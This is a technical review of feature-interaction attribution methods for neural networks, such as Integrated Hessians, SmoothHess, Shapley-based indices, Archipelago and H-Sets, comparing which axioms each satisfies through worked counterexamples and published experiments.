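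Large values can also occur without smoothing. Let f = max(x_1, x_2 + 0.05), again with a zero baseline and the input (1, 0.9). The path now crosses the kink halfway, at a shallow angle. Without smoothing, φ_1(z) = z_1(1 − 0.05/(z_1 − z_2)) beyond the kink, and applying Integrated Gradients again gives Γ_12 = −4.5 ln 2 ≈ −3.12, even though the output rises by only 0.95 and the mixed difference is −0.9. Because the path runs nearly parallel to the kink, a small change in x_2 moves the crossing point a long way, which makes φ_1 very sensitive to x_2. Here SoftPlus converges to the correct value of Γ_12, but that value is a poor measure of the two features' joint effect.

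Janizek and colleagues present the smoothing as a benefit in its own right. They illustrate with β = 10 that the gradients along the path point in more similar directions after smoothing, and they show that a smaller β needs fewer integration points. Both observations are about ease of computation and don't establish that the smoothed values are closer to the interactions in the original network.

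### Smoothing the output with Gaussian noise

Torop and colleagues object that SoftPlus gives only coarse control, because it smooths every internal unit separately and the combined effect on the output is hard to predict. Dombrowski and colleagues had proved that, for one ReLU unit, the SoftPlus gradient equals the average of the ReLU gradient over randomly perturbed inputs. Their result doesn't extend to networks with more units or layers. SmoothHess, the method of Torop and colleagues, does the averaging on the network as a whole. It uses the smoothed function

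h(x) = average of f(x + δ), with δ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix C

and takes the Hessian of h at the input. The gradient of the same function h is SmoothGrad, an older attribution method that averages the network's gradient over noisy copies of the input.

Averaging the network's Hessians over noisy copies wouldn't help, since nearly all of them are zero. Torop and colleagues instead extend Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions, to show that

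∇²h(x) = average of C⁻¹ δ (∇f(x + δ))ᵀ

for any Lipschitz function f, which includes every ReLU network. If the noise has the same variance s² for every feature, entry (i, j) is the average of δ_i ∂_j f(x + δ)/s². It is positive if the slope in feature j tends to be larger where the noise has raised feature i. The method needs only gradients of the original network, which standard software computes correctly.

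In practice, the estimate averages over n random draws. Entry (i, j) uses the noise in feature i times the slope in feature j, while entry (j, i) uses the noise in feature j times the slope in feature i. The two estimates therefore differ, and the gap between them reflects sampling error. The last step averages the matrix with its transpose, which makes the output symmetric.

That error can be large. For f = x_1 + x_2, the true interaction is zero, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.71/(s√n), or 0.22 with s = 0.1 and 1,000 draws. Pairing each draw with its negative removes the error for linear functions. Torop and colleagues prove a bound on the number of draws for a given accuracy ε, and this bound grows with the number of features and with 1/ε². The matrix takes time and memory proportional to the square of the number of features. They estimate that it has about 10¹⁰ entries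 for a typical ImageNet image.

SmoothHess is local, so the interaction it reports depends on how close the input is to a kink relative to s. For ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) at the input (1, 1), the interaction is 0.21 with s = 0.5 and practically zero with s = 0.1, because the smaller noise almost never reaches the kink. On the kink itself, at (½, ½), the interaction is 0.56 with s = 0.5 and 2.82 with s = 0.1. Like β, s determines which kinks affect the interaction, but s is measured in the same units as the inputs. With many features, normal noise concentrates near a sphere of radius s√d, so Torop and colleagues set s to r/√d to capture behaviour at a distance of about r.

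#### The experiments

Their comparison with SoftPlus starts with a toy problem in which a six-layer ReLU network memorises the target Kx_1x_2, where K is 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants of the plane. At the origin, where the quadrants meet, SmoothHess returns an interaction of about 2.5, the mean of the four values, for every noise variance above roughly 0.003. The Hessian of the SoftPlus network passes through 2.5 only briefly, for β between 100 and about 3,000. This shows that SoftPlus weights the surroundings of a point unevenly. But 2.5 is correct only if the goal is an even average over all directions, which SmoothHess computes by design. For the prediction at (1, 1) relative to a zero baseline, for example, the target's mixed difference is 5.

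In a second test, they use each method's gradient and Hessian to build a quadratic approximation of the network around an input, then measure its mean squared error within a given radius. For the score of the predicted class on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, the errors are:

| | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothHess with SmoothGrad | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |
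| SoftPlus Hessian and gradient | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad alone | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| Plain gradient | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |

SmoothHess has the lowest error in all 18 combinations of data set, output and radius, although Torop and colleagues tried only three noise levels for it and more than a hundred values of β for SoftPlus. The margin varies a lot. For class scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its error is only 17 to 20% lower than SoftPlus's.

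The third test uses the approximations to construct adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input meant to change the predicted class. With changes of size 0.4 on CIFAR-10, 15% of predictions stay the same under the SmoothHess attack, 23.5% under the SoftPlus attack and 17% under the attack based on SmoothGrad alone. At size 1, SmoothGrad alone does better, with 0% against 4.5%. So most of the advantage over SoftPlus in this test comes from how the gradient is smoothed, and the interactions add a little.

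These tests compare Gaussian smoothing with the SoftPlus Hessian at the input, without a path or baseline, so none of them involves Integrated Hessians. They are good evidence that Gaussian smoothing describes a ReLU network near a point better than SoftPlus does, but they don't show which kind of smoothing gives better values for a prediction relative to a baseline.

#### The axioms that SmoothHess keeps

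| Axiom | SmoothHess | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction symmetry | Yes | h has continuous derivatives of every order |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | The noise acts on the input, so only f matters |
| Interaction linearity | Yes | Averages and derivatives are linear in f |
| Symmetry preservation, corrected form | Yes, if the noise treats both features alike | Swapping the features then leaves h unchanged |
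| Null feature | Yes, apart from sampling error | If f ignores a feature, so does h |
| Interaction completeness | No | For x_1x_2 the entries sum to 2, but the output rises by 1 |
| Self-completeness | No | For f = x_1 the diagonal entry is 0, not 1 |
| Interaction sensitivity | No | It fails for x_1x_2 in the same way as completeness |

The method satisfies implementation invariance, unlike the SoftPlus replacement, but it doesn't satisfy any axiom that refers to a baseline. Applying Integrated Hessians to h would satisfy those axioms, with attributions that sum to h(x) − h(x′). This would require estimating the smoothed gradient and Hessian at many points along the path, and the interactions would still diverge at ties. For max(x_1, x_2) on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the mixed partial derivative of h is −0.28/s at every point, which gives Γ_12 = −0.07/s. As the noise shrinks and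 h approaches the original function, the magnitude of Γ_12 grows without limit, as it does for SoftPlus.

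## Which interaction methods satisfy which axioms

In an appendix, Janizek and colleagues compare nine interaction methods on six properties: completeness, interaction sensitivity, implementation invariance, symmetry preservation, linearity, and a recursive axiom from game theory. They leave out interaction symmetry, which every method satisfies except Deep Feature Interaction Maps, which can give different values for Γ_ij and Γ_ji even on smooth models. Neural Interaction Detection is symmetric but has none of the other six properties. Checking each method directly also changes some of the published findings.

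As before, the examples use a zero baseline and an input of ones unless stated otherwise.

### Methods based on second derivatives

The simplest method is the Hessian at the input, Γ_ij = ∂_j∂_i f(x). It is linear, depends only on f, and is symmetric wherever the second derivatives are continuous. But it doesn't use a baseline, so it fails completeness and interaction sensitivity. For f(x) = x_1x_3, the entry for features 1 and 3 is 1 even when x_3 equals its baseline, but interaction sensitivity requires it to be 0 in that case.

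Integrated Hessians satisfies all seven axioms for C² functions, using the corrected form of symmetry preservation. Expected Hessians, the version with many baselines, satisfies most of them too. Its entries add up to f(x) minus the average output at the baselines. Symmetry preservation also requires that swapping the two features leave the distribution of baselines unchanged. If x_1 is 0 in every baseline and x_2 is usually ½, the method can treat them differently even when the model is symmetric in them.

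Janizek and colleagues describe Expected Hessians as Expected Gradients applied to itself, where Expected Gradients is the version of Integrated Gradients with many baselines. But their formula uses the same baseline in both applications, whereas applying Expected Gradients twice draws a separate baseline each time. For x_1x_2 at the input (1, 1), with two equally likely baselines, (0, 0) and (1, 1), their formula averages the Integrated Hessians values ¼ and 0, so Γ_12 = ⅛. Applying Expected Gradients twice gives Γ_12 = 0. For this model, the two results differ by half the covariance of the two features among the baselines.

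### Shapley-based values are symmetric without smoothness

Shapley-based methods treat the features as players in a cooperative game. Let v(T) be the model's output when the features in the set T take their input values and all others take their baseline values. The mixed difference in the context T, where T contains neither i nor j, is

δ_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The methods differ in how they weight the contexts. In 1999, Grabisch and Roubens proposed the Shapley interaction index:

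SII_ij = Σ_T [|T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!] δ_ij(T)

These weights add up to 1 and make every context size, from 0 to d − 2, equally likely.

Swapping i and j changes neither the mixed difference nor the weights, so the index is symmetric for every function f, including discontinuous ones such as decision trees and quantised networks.

Integrated Gradients applied twice gave asymmetric interactions for the earlier model with hard expert selection, which outputs x_1 when x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1 and 3x_2 otherwise. For the same model, v is 0 with neither feature, 1 with only feature 1, 0 with only feature 2, and 3 with both, so the mixed difference is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2 in either order.

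### Completeness and the recursive axiom

The recursive axiom defines the interactions of larger groups from those of smaller ones. For a pair, it requires

SII_ij = φ_i(with j always present) − φ_i(with j always absent)

where φ_i is the Shapley value of feature i among the remaining d − 1 features. For x_1x_2, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1 if feature 2 is always present and 0 if it is always absent, so the index is 1. Writing out both Shapley values as averages over contexts gives the formula for SII_ij above. Similarly, the interaction of three features is the difference between two pairwise interactions.

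This recursion starts from the Shapley values of single features, which already add up to the whole change in output. Adding the interactions therefore makes the total wrong unless they cancel. For x_1x_2, the single-feature values are ½ and ½ and the interaction is 1, for a total of 2, but the output rises by 1. Janizek and colleagues say that the index gives up completeness to satisfy the recursive axiom, and that which of the two is preferable seems subjective.

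The index is also credited with interaction sensitivity, but it satisfies only half of that axiom. It assigns zero to features that stay at the baseline, as the axiom requires. The axiom also requires the main effects and the interaction of the two changed features to sum to the change in output, and for the function x_1x_2 they don't.

SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for tree ensembles, restore completeness by adjusting the main effects:

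Γ_ij = SII_ij / 2 for i ≠ j, and Γ_ii = φ_i − Σ_{j≠i} Γ_ij

Each row then sums to the feature's Shapley value by construction. For x_1x_2, both interactions are ½ and both main effects are 0. For the model with hard expert selection, both interactions are 1 and the main effects are 1 and 0. These four values add up to the full change of 3.

The Shapley–Taylor index restores completeness by changing the weights. For main effects and pairs, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give it as

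ST_i = v({i}) − v(∅) and ST_ij = (2/d) Σ_T δ_ij(T) / C(d − 1, |T|)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. These weights come from switching the features from baseline to input in a random order. The context T is the set of features that switch before both i and j.

Suppose the order is 1, 2, …, d. When feature j switches, the output changes by j's effect alone plus δ_ij for each earlier feature i, measured with the features before i already switched, because the mixed differences telescope. Adding these changes over all features gives the total change in output. Averaging over all orders preserves this total, so the index is complete.

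If each pair's Shapley–Taylor value is divided equally between Γ_ij and Γ_ji, each row of Γ sums to that feature's Shapley value. This is because the row sums are complete and linear, treat interchangeable features alike, and are zero for any feature that the model ignores. Shapley proved that his value is the only attribution for cooperative games that has these properties. The row sums therefore provide the relationship between Shapley values and interactions that Janizek and colleagues say the index lacks.

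The same argument applies to Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar published in 2023. Faith-Shap uses weighted least squares to approximate v(T) by a constant plus one coefficient for each feature in T and one for each pair in T. The approximation must be exact when all features are absent and when all are present, so the values are complete. They are symmetric because each unordered pair has only one coefficient. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor share most of their axioms. An added rule about where joint effects may go makes the Shapley–Taylor index unique, while Faith-Shap is unique because it must approximate v well.

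### Methods that use the network's internal structure

Neural Interaction Detection scores a pair of features using the first-layer units they both feed into. For each unit, it multiplies the smaller of the two features' absolute weights by a measure of the unit's influence on the output, computed from the absolute weights of later layers. The score is the sum over all units. The method is symmetric because the smaller of two numbers doesn't depend on their order. But it uses neither the input nor the baseline, so it gives one ranking of pairs for the whole model.

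The symmetry guarantees little. If a network computes x_1 + x_2 and we add two units that both compute ReLU(x_1 + x_3), with output weights of 1 and −1, the new units cancel and the function doesn't change. Yet the value for features 1 and 3 rises by 1 + 1 = 2, while the value for features 2 and 3 stays the same. The method thus violates implementation invariance and symmetry preservation, and assigns an interaction to a feature that doesn't affect the output. It also violates linearity, because f and −f get the same values.

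Contextual Decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues introduced for recurrent networks and Singh and colleagues extended to feed-forward and convolutional ones, splits the signal in each layer into two parts. One part comes from a chosen group of features and the other from everything else. A linear layer transforms each part separately and divides its bias between them in proportion to their absolute sizes. A ReLU unit gives the group ReLU(its part) and assigns the remainder of the output to everything else. The group's score is its part of the final output, and the interaction is

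Γ_ij = score({i, j}) − score({i}) − score({j})

The groups {i, j} and {j, i} are the same set, so this method is also symmetric.

Janizek and colleagues point out that dividing the bias violates implementation invariance. Consider ReLU(2x_1 − x_2) at the input (1, 1). Without any bias, the scores of the two features are ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−1) = 0, and the pair's score is 1, so the interaction is −1. Now insert two linear layers before the ReLU, one that adds 3 and one that subtracts 3. The function is the same, but the calculation for feature 1 changes:

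1. Its part starts at 2 and the rest at −1.
2. It receives two thirds of the added 3, which raises it to 4, and the remaining third brings the rest to 0.
3. It then takes the whole subtraction of 3, which leaves 1.

The same steps give feature 2 a score of 0. The pair's score is still 1, so the interaction is now 1 − 1 − 0 = 0.

This example also contradicts the paper's claim that the method preserves symmetry by definition. If a model adds ReLU(2x_1 − x_3) and ReLU(2x_2 − x_3), with the two extra layers only in the branch for x_2, then features 1 and 2 are interchangeable in the function, but their interactions with feature 3 are −1 and 0. The claim holds only if the weights are symmetric in the two features.

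### Deep Feature Interaction Maps

Greenside and colleagues designed Deep Feature Interaction Maps for DNA sequences, whose features have only a few possible values. The method changes one feature and measures how much the attribution of another changes. In its simplest form, with the changed feature set to its baseline,

Γ_ij = φ_i(x) − φ_i(x with x_j at its baseline)

Janizek and colleagues write that the method can inherit properties from the attribution method it uses. Linearity and implementation invariance carry over, since the formula only subtracts two attributions. Interaction symmetry does not follow from the properties of Integrated Gradients. For x_1²x_2, Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 two thirds of the output and feature 2 one third. Setting either feature to zero reduces both attributions to zero, so Γ_12 is ⅔ of the output and Γ_21 is ⅓. The function has derivatives of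 every order, so a lack of smoothness can't explain the difference.

Γ is always symmetric when computed from Shapley values, because they satisfy what game theorists call balanced contributions, which means that removing feature j changes feature i's value by as much as removing i changes j's. For x_1²x_2, each feature's Shapley value is ½ and falls to 0 when the other feature is absent, so Γ_12 = Γ_21 = ½.

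### Methods for groups of features

Tsang and colleagues divide their method, Archipelago, into a detector and an attribution rule. The detector is ArchDetect, the non-linear method described earlier. With the two contexts written as sets, its value is

Γ_ij = ½ [δ_ij(all other features)² + δ_ij(∅)²] / (Δ_iΔ_j)²

This value is symmetric and depends only on f, but isn't complete. If feature i equals its baseline, the formula is 0/0. Tsang and colleagues avoid this in their experiments on text and images by replacing both step sizes with 1.

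ArchDetect tests each pair of features in only two contexts, with the other features either all at their input values or all at their baseline values. This assumes that interactions among more than three features don't require a mix of the two. If the assumption fails, a pair's value can be zero even though the features interact. For example, in x_1x_2x_3(1 − x_4), with inputs of 1 and baselines of 0, features 1 and 2 interact only when x_3 is at its input value and x_4 is at its baseline. ArchDetect doesn't test that context, so Γ_12 = 0.

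ArchDetect then merges overlapping pairs into separate groups. ArchAttribute gives each group G the score

φ(G) = v(G) − v(∅)

which is the change in output when only that group switches from baseline to input. The scores add up to the whole change if the groups don't interact with one another. For x_1x_2 + x_3, the groups {1, 2} and {3} each get 1. For x_1x_2 + x_2x_3, the two pairs overlap, so all three features form one group with a score of 2, and the result no longer shows which features interact directly.

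*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) also detects groups first and scores them afterwards, but uses the Hessian to find groups of pixels. Within a region outlined by an image segmentation model, it starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients attribution. It adds pixels whose Hessian entry with the starting pixel exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, and continues from the strongest of these until the group is full. For ImageNet, the limit is five groups of 2,000 pixels.

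The threshold applies to the signed entry rather than its absolute value, so even a strong negative interaction never qualifies. For example, the function x_1 + x_2 − 2x_1x_2 has a mixed partial derivative of −2, so its interaction does not qualify.

For ReLU networks, Mehrotra and colleagues found the interactions from a SoftPlus approximation noisy, so they used another approximation with a small positive constant τ. Their printed formula gives the slope of the replacement unit as 1 + z/√(z² + τ) for z < 0 and z/√(z² + τ) for z ≥ 0. This slope jumps from 1 to 0 at z = 0, so the replacement doesn't give the network continuous second derivatives.

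To score a group, the method draws random subsets T of it. For each subset, it integrates the absolute slope of f in the direction in which the features of T change, then adds up the results:

a(G) = Σ_T ∫₀¹ |∇f(x′ + tΔ) · u_T| dt

where u_T has length 1 and points from baseline to input in the features of T. Mehrotra and colleagues claim nine axioms for this score, including non-negativity, linearity and sensitivity, but no method can satisfy these three together. By linearity, the score for −f is minus the score for f. If neither may be negative, both must be zero, which violates sensitivity.

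The absolute value makes the score non-negative but not linear. The published proof of linearity and the published algorithm both omit the absolute value, so the algorithm is linear but can produce negative scores.

The paper also claims that the scores add up to at most the change in output. For x_1 + x_2, drawing each non-empty subset once gives a total of 1 + 1 + √2 ≈ 3.41, but the output rises by only 2. The score also doesn't measure interaction, since the pair gets √2 even though the features in this model don't interact. The paper motivates the score with the Harsanyi dividend, the game-theoretic name for the mixed difference of a group, but the formula leaves out the minus signs that would remove the features' separate effects.

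### The methods compared

The table assumes continuous second derivatives for the three derivative-based methods and uses the corrected form of symmetry preservation. It omits the recursive axiom because only the Shapley interaction index fully satisfies it.

| Method | Completeness | Interaction sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Linearity | Symmetry preservation | Interaction symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
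| Hessian at the input | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Hessians | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected Hessians | Yes, relative to the average baseline output | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the baselines treat both features alike | Yes |
| Shapley interaction index | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for any f |
| SHAP interaction values, Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for any f |
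| Neural Interaction Detection | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, for any network |
| Contextual Decomposition | No | No | No | No | If the weights treat both features alike | Yes, for any network |
| ArchDetect | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for any f |
| Deep Feature Interaction Maps | No | No | Depends on the attribution method | Depends on the attribution method | Depends on the attribution method | With Shapley values, but not with Integrated Gradients |
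| ArchAttribute (groups) | If the groups don't interact | Yes | Yes | Yes, for fixed groups | Yes | Groups have no order |
| H-Sets (groups) | No | Non-zero score only | Scoring step only | No | Yes, apart from sampling error | Groups have no order |

Four methods satisfy every axiom in the table without further conditions on the baselines. Of these, only Integrated Hessians requires a smooth model. Completeness and linearity distinguish the methods better than interaction symmetry, which does little to separate them because both the best and the least principled methods satisfy it.

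### The dispute over ArchAttribute

Tsang and colleagues compared their method, ArchAttribute, with Integrated Hessians and concluded that ArchAttribute's scores were easier to interpret. Their main example is a sentence from Janizek and colleagues, "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Integrated Hessians gives positive interactions between the negative adjectives. Janizek and colleagues explain this as saturation, meaning that each additional negative word matters less once the sentence is negative. Tsang and colleagues respond that "bad" and "awful" together make a review more negative, so the pair's attribution should be negative.

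The mixed difference and ArchAttribute can give opposite signs for the same pair and both be right, because they measure different quantities. Suppose a sentiment score is 0 for the empty baseline, −2 with only "bad", −2 with only "awful" and −3 with both. The mixed difference is −3 + 2 + 2 − 0 = +1, because the two words together lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects. ArchAttribute gives −3, the effect of the two words together. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the first quantity a marginal interaction and the second a total interaction, which includes the features' separate effects (−2 − 2 + 1 = −3).

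Janizek and colleagues make the same objection more formally. They prove that, for the groups Archipelago is meant to find, ArchAttribute equals the group Shapley value, which measures a whole group's contribution as if it were a single player. If a group G doesn't interact with anything outside it, switching it on changes the output by the same amount in every context:

v(G) − v(∅) = v(G ∪ S) − v(S) for every S outside G

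The group Shapley value is a weighted average of the right-hand side over all S, so it equals the left-hand side, which is the ArchAttribute score. The proof requires that the group not interact with features outside it. In x_1x_2x_3, the group {1, 2} interacts with x_3, and the two scores differ: ArchAttribute gives 0, but the group Shapley value is ½.

The experiments in Tsang and colleagues support this reading. They measured how well the scores for phrases correlated with human sentiment labels, using the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores on a BERT language model:

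| Method | Correlation with phrase labels |
|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.836 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.737 |
| Change in output when the phrase is removed | 0.639 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.286 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.128 |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.018 |

A human label describes the sentiment of the whole phrase, so the test favours methods that measure total contribution. Integrated Gradients and simple removal do far better than the three interaction methods, even though neither isolates interactions. The results are good evidence that ArchAttribute measures a phrase's total effect well, but not that Integrated Hessians measures interactions badly.

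If a group of features has no interactions with features outside it, its entries in the Integrated Hessians matrix, including main effects, sum to its ArchAttribute score. For x_1x_2 + x_3, the four entries for features 1 and 2 are ¼ each and add up to 1. The matrix therefore gives both the pairwise values and the group total, but the pairwise values can't be recovered from the total alone.

### The case for directed interactions

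Requiring Γ_ij = Γ_ji prevents an interaction value from showing some useful distinctions, such as when one feature makes another redundant but the reverse isn't true. Suppose a model predicts house prices from a postcode and a city. Relative to the baseline, the prediction rises by 10 with only the postcode, by 6 with only the city and by 10 with both. The city therefore adds nothing once the postcode is present, while the postcode still adds 4 once the city is present. The mixed difference is 10 − 10 − 6 + 0 = −6 in either order, so a symmetric value can't indicate which feature one could leave out.

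*Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, by Masoomi and colleagues, proposes a method for such cases. It uses an ordinary attribution method (the Shapley value in their experiments) to measure how important one feature is given that another is present. This gives two numbers per pair, which become the weights of arrows in a directed graph. In the house price example, the city has importance 0 given the postcode, and the postcode has importance 4 given the city. The graph can show which features are most influential and which are interchangeable because each makes the others redundant. Masoomi and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing ones on image, text, census and gene data, among others.

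The main reply in favour of symmetry is that a joint effect belongs to the pair. In any context T, the contribution of feature i once j is present splits into two parts:

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {j}) = [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] + δ_ij(T)

The first part is the contribution of i without j, and the second is the mixed difference, which is symmetric. This gives 6 − 6 = 0 for the city and 10 − 6 = 4 for the postcode. The two directed values differ only because the features have different effects on their own. In a given context, the separate effects and the symmetric interaction therefore determine both directed values.

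This reply doesn't apply to every asymmetric method. In the example of x_1²x_2, neither feature has any effect without the other, yet Deep Feature Interaction Maps with Integrated Gradients gives ⅔ and ⅓. This asymmetry comes from how Integrated Gradients divides the joint effect between the features, so it doesn't show that one feature makes the other redundant.

A symmetric value is the right choice for measuring how much a combination of features adds beyond their separate effects, and for dividing a prediction into parts that sum to it. A directed value is better for deciding whether a feature is still needed once another is available, for example when choosing which measurements to collect.

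## How methods that satisfy the same axioms divide a joint effect differently

The axioms compared so far fix the total but not how to divide an effect that several features produce together. Integrated Hessians, SHAP interaction values, the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap satisfy all of these axioms, yet they can divide the same effect differently. For x_1x_2x_3 at (1, 1, 1), Integrated Hessians gives each pair of features 2/9, the Shapley–Taylor index gives it 1/3, and SHAP interaction values and Faith-Shap give it 1/2.

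### Splitting a function into pure interactions

To compare such methods, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn first split the model into pure interactions, one for each group of features. A pure interaction of a group S is a function that depends on every feature in S and no others, and is zero whenever any feature in S is at its baseline. With a zero baseline, x_1x_2 is a pure interaction of features 1 and 2, but x_1 + x_1x_2 is not, because it equals x_1 when x_2 is 0.

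Every function is a sum of pure interactions, and there is only one such sum. The part for group S is

f_S(x) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

where v(T) is again the output with the features in T at their input values and all others at the baseline. For a single feature, this is v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of switching on that feature alone. For a pair, it is the mixed difference with every other feature at the baseline. For three features, it is what remains of the change in output after subtracting the three single effects and the three pairwise ones.

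Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example function a + bx_1² + c sin x_2 + dx_1x_2², with a zero baseline. Setting x_2 to 0 leaves a + bx_1², and subtracting the constant a gives bx_1² as the part for feature 1. The same steps with x_1 set to 0 give c sin x_2 for feature 2. The remaining term, dx_1x_2², is the pure interaction of the pair.

The split depends on the baseline. With the baseline (1, 1), the product becomes

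x_1x_2 = 1 + (x_1 − 1) + (x_2 − 1) + (x_1 − 1)(x_2 − 1)

At the input (2, 3), the output has risen by 5, of which 1 comes from feature 1 alone, 2 from feature 2 alone and 2 from their interaction. With a zero baseline, the output rises by 6, all from the interaction.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that these parts are the only way to give every non-empty group a value while satisfying four axioms. Two of them are completeness and null feature, and the other two are:

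- Baseline test: a group gets zero if the output stays constant whenever all features outside the group are at the baseline.
- Limited linearity: adding a function for which a group's value is zero doesn't change that group's value.

The proof starts with the smallest groups and works up. The baseline test and limited linearity imply that the value for S depends only on f with all features outside S held at the baseline. For a single feature, this restricted function depends on one input, so all other groups receive zero by the null feature axiom, and the feature receives the whole change, v({i}) − v(∅), by completeness. For a larger group, completeness determines its value once the values of its subgroups are known.

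### A method as a sharing rule

Ten features form 1,023 non-empty groups, but a pairwise method reports only 55 values, 10 for single features and 45 for unordered pairs. It has to assign the effects of larger groups to some of these values.

A linear method's values for f are the sums of its values for the parts f_S. If the method is also complete, its values for each part add up to that part's output, and the null feature axiom confines them to features in S. The method is therefore a rule for dividing each pure interaction. The Shapley value divides f_S equally among the features in S. The Shapley–Taylor index assigns each single-feature part to its feature and each pairwise part to its pair, and divides each larger part equally among its pairs.

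Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write each share as a fraction of f_S(x). This works for Shapley-based methods but not always for gradient-based ones. The function x_1²x_2 − x_1x_2² is a pure interaction whose output at (1, 1) is zero, but Integrated Hessians gives it main effects of 1/3 and −1/3, which can't be fractions of zero. For gradient-based methods, it is safer to state the sharing rule for monomials, the products of powers that make up a Taylor series.

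### The objection to Integrated Hessians

For methods that report only groups of limited size, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn adapt the baseline test. In the pairwise case, a pure interaction of features i and j should go entirely to the pair:

Γ_ii = Γ_jj = 0 and Γ_ij + Γ_ji = f(x)

Integrated Hessians fails this test for x_1x_2. With a zero baseline, neither feature has any effect alone, but at (1, 1) all four entries of the interaction matrix are ¼, so the method assigns half of the joint effect to the main effects.

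Integrated Hessians never assigns the pair more than half of a monomial in two features. If the exponents are a and b, the pair's share is 2ab/(a + b)², which is half when a = b and less otherwise. For x_1¹⁰⁰x_2, the share is about 2%, although the output is zero unless both features are present. In the polynomial version of XOR, x_1 + x_2 − 2x_1x_2, each feature alone raises the output by 1, and the interaction lowers it by 2. Integrated Hessians assigns main effects of ½ and a pairwise value of −1, so it understates both by half.

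Applying the same method twice causes this. Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 the attribution φ_1 = x_1x_2/2, which depends equally on both features, so the second application assigns half of φ_1 to feature 1 as a main effect. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the same problem when they apply the Shapley value twice, so it doesn't come from using gradients.

### The stricter interaction distribution axiom

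The baseline test doesn't specify how a pairwise method should treat interactions of three or more features. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) introduced a stricter axiom, interaction distribution, that also covers these. For a pairwise method, this axiom prevents interactions of any size from contributing to main effects. Each main effect is then v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of that feature alone, and every larger interaction must be assigned to pairs.

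This gives main effects a clear meaning but ignores how a feature behaves when others are present. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) illustrates the problem with a task for 11 people. One person alone produces nothing, and a team of n ≥ 2 produces n − p · n(n − 1)/2, where p is the chance that a given pair fails to cooperate.

With p = 0.2, the full team of 11 produces 11 − 0.2 · 55 = 0. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each person 0 because nobody produces anything alone, so by completeness and symmetry all 55 pairs also get 0. With p = 0.1, the full team produces 5.5, so the index gives each pair +0.1 even though the formula subtracts 0.1 for each pair. Tsai and colleagues argue that values close to 1 for each person and −p for each pair are more reasonable. For p = 0.2, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191.

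Faith-Shap describes teams of most sizes well, but it assigns a main effect of 0.95 to someone who produces nothing alone. This is an error if a main effect should measure what a feature does by itself, but not if it should measure the feature's typical contribution with others present.

### Augmented Integrated Hessians and Sum of Powers

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose two gradient-based methods that pass the baseline test. The first, augmented Integrated Hessians, removes all single-feature and pairwise parts from f, gives them directly to their own groups, and applies Integrated Hessians to what remains:

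IH*_T(f) = f_T(x) + IH_T(f − Σ_{|S|≤2} f_S)

Here T is a single feature or an unordered pair, and IH_T is its ordinary Integrated Hessians value.

The second, Sum of Powers, also satisfies interaction distribution. It divides a monomial in three or more features among the pairs in proportion to the sum of each pair's exponents. The table shows the shares under each rule, where m_i is the exponent of feature i, |m| is the sum of all exponents, and s is the number of features in the monomial.

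| Monomial in | Integrated Hessians | Augmented Integrated Hessians | Sum of Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | All to that feature | All to that feature | All to that feature |
| Two features | m_i²/\|m\|² to each feature, 2m_im_j/\|m\|² to the pair | All to the pair | All to the pair |
| Three or more features | m_i²/\|m\|² to each feature, 2m_im_j/\|m\|² to each pair | Same as Integrated Hessians | (m_i + m_j)/((s − 1)\|m\|) to each pair, nothing to single features |

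Augmented Integrated Hessians only partly fixes the problem of assigning main effects to features that have no effect alone. It assigns no main effects for x_1x_2, but it assigns each feature a main effect of 1/9 for x_1x_2x_3, where no feature has an effect alone either.

### What Integrated Hessians keeps in exchange

Each row of the Integrated Hessians matrix sums to the corresponding feature's Integrated Gradients attribution. No method can combine this row property with both interaction symmetry and the baseline test. For example, the attributions for x_1²x_2 at (1, 1) are ⅔ and ⅓. The baseline test sets both main effects to zero, so the row property requires Γ_12 = ⅔ and Γ_21 = ⅓, but interaction symmetry requires them to be equal.

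Integrated Hessians fails the baseline test. Augmented Integrated Hessians passes it, but if each pair's value is divided equally between Γ_12 and Γ_21, both rows sum to ½, so the row property fails.

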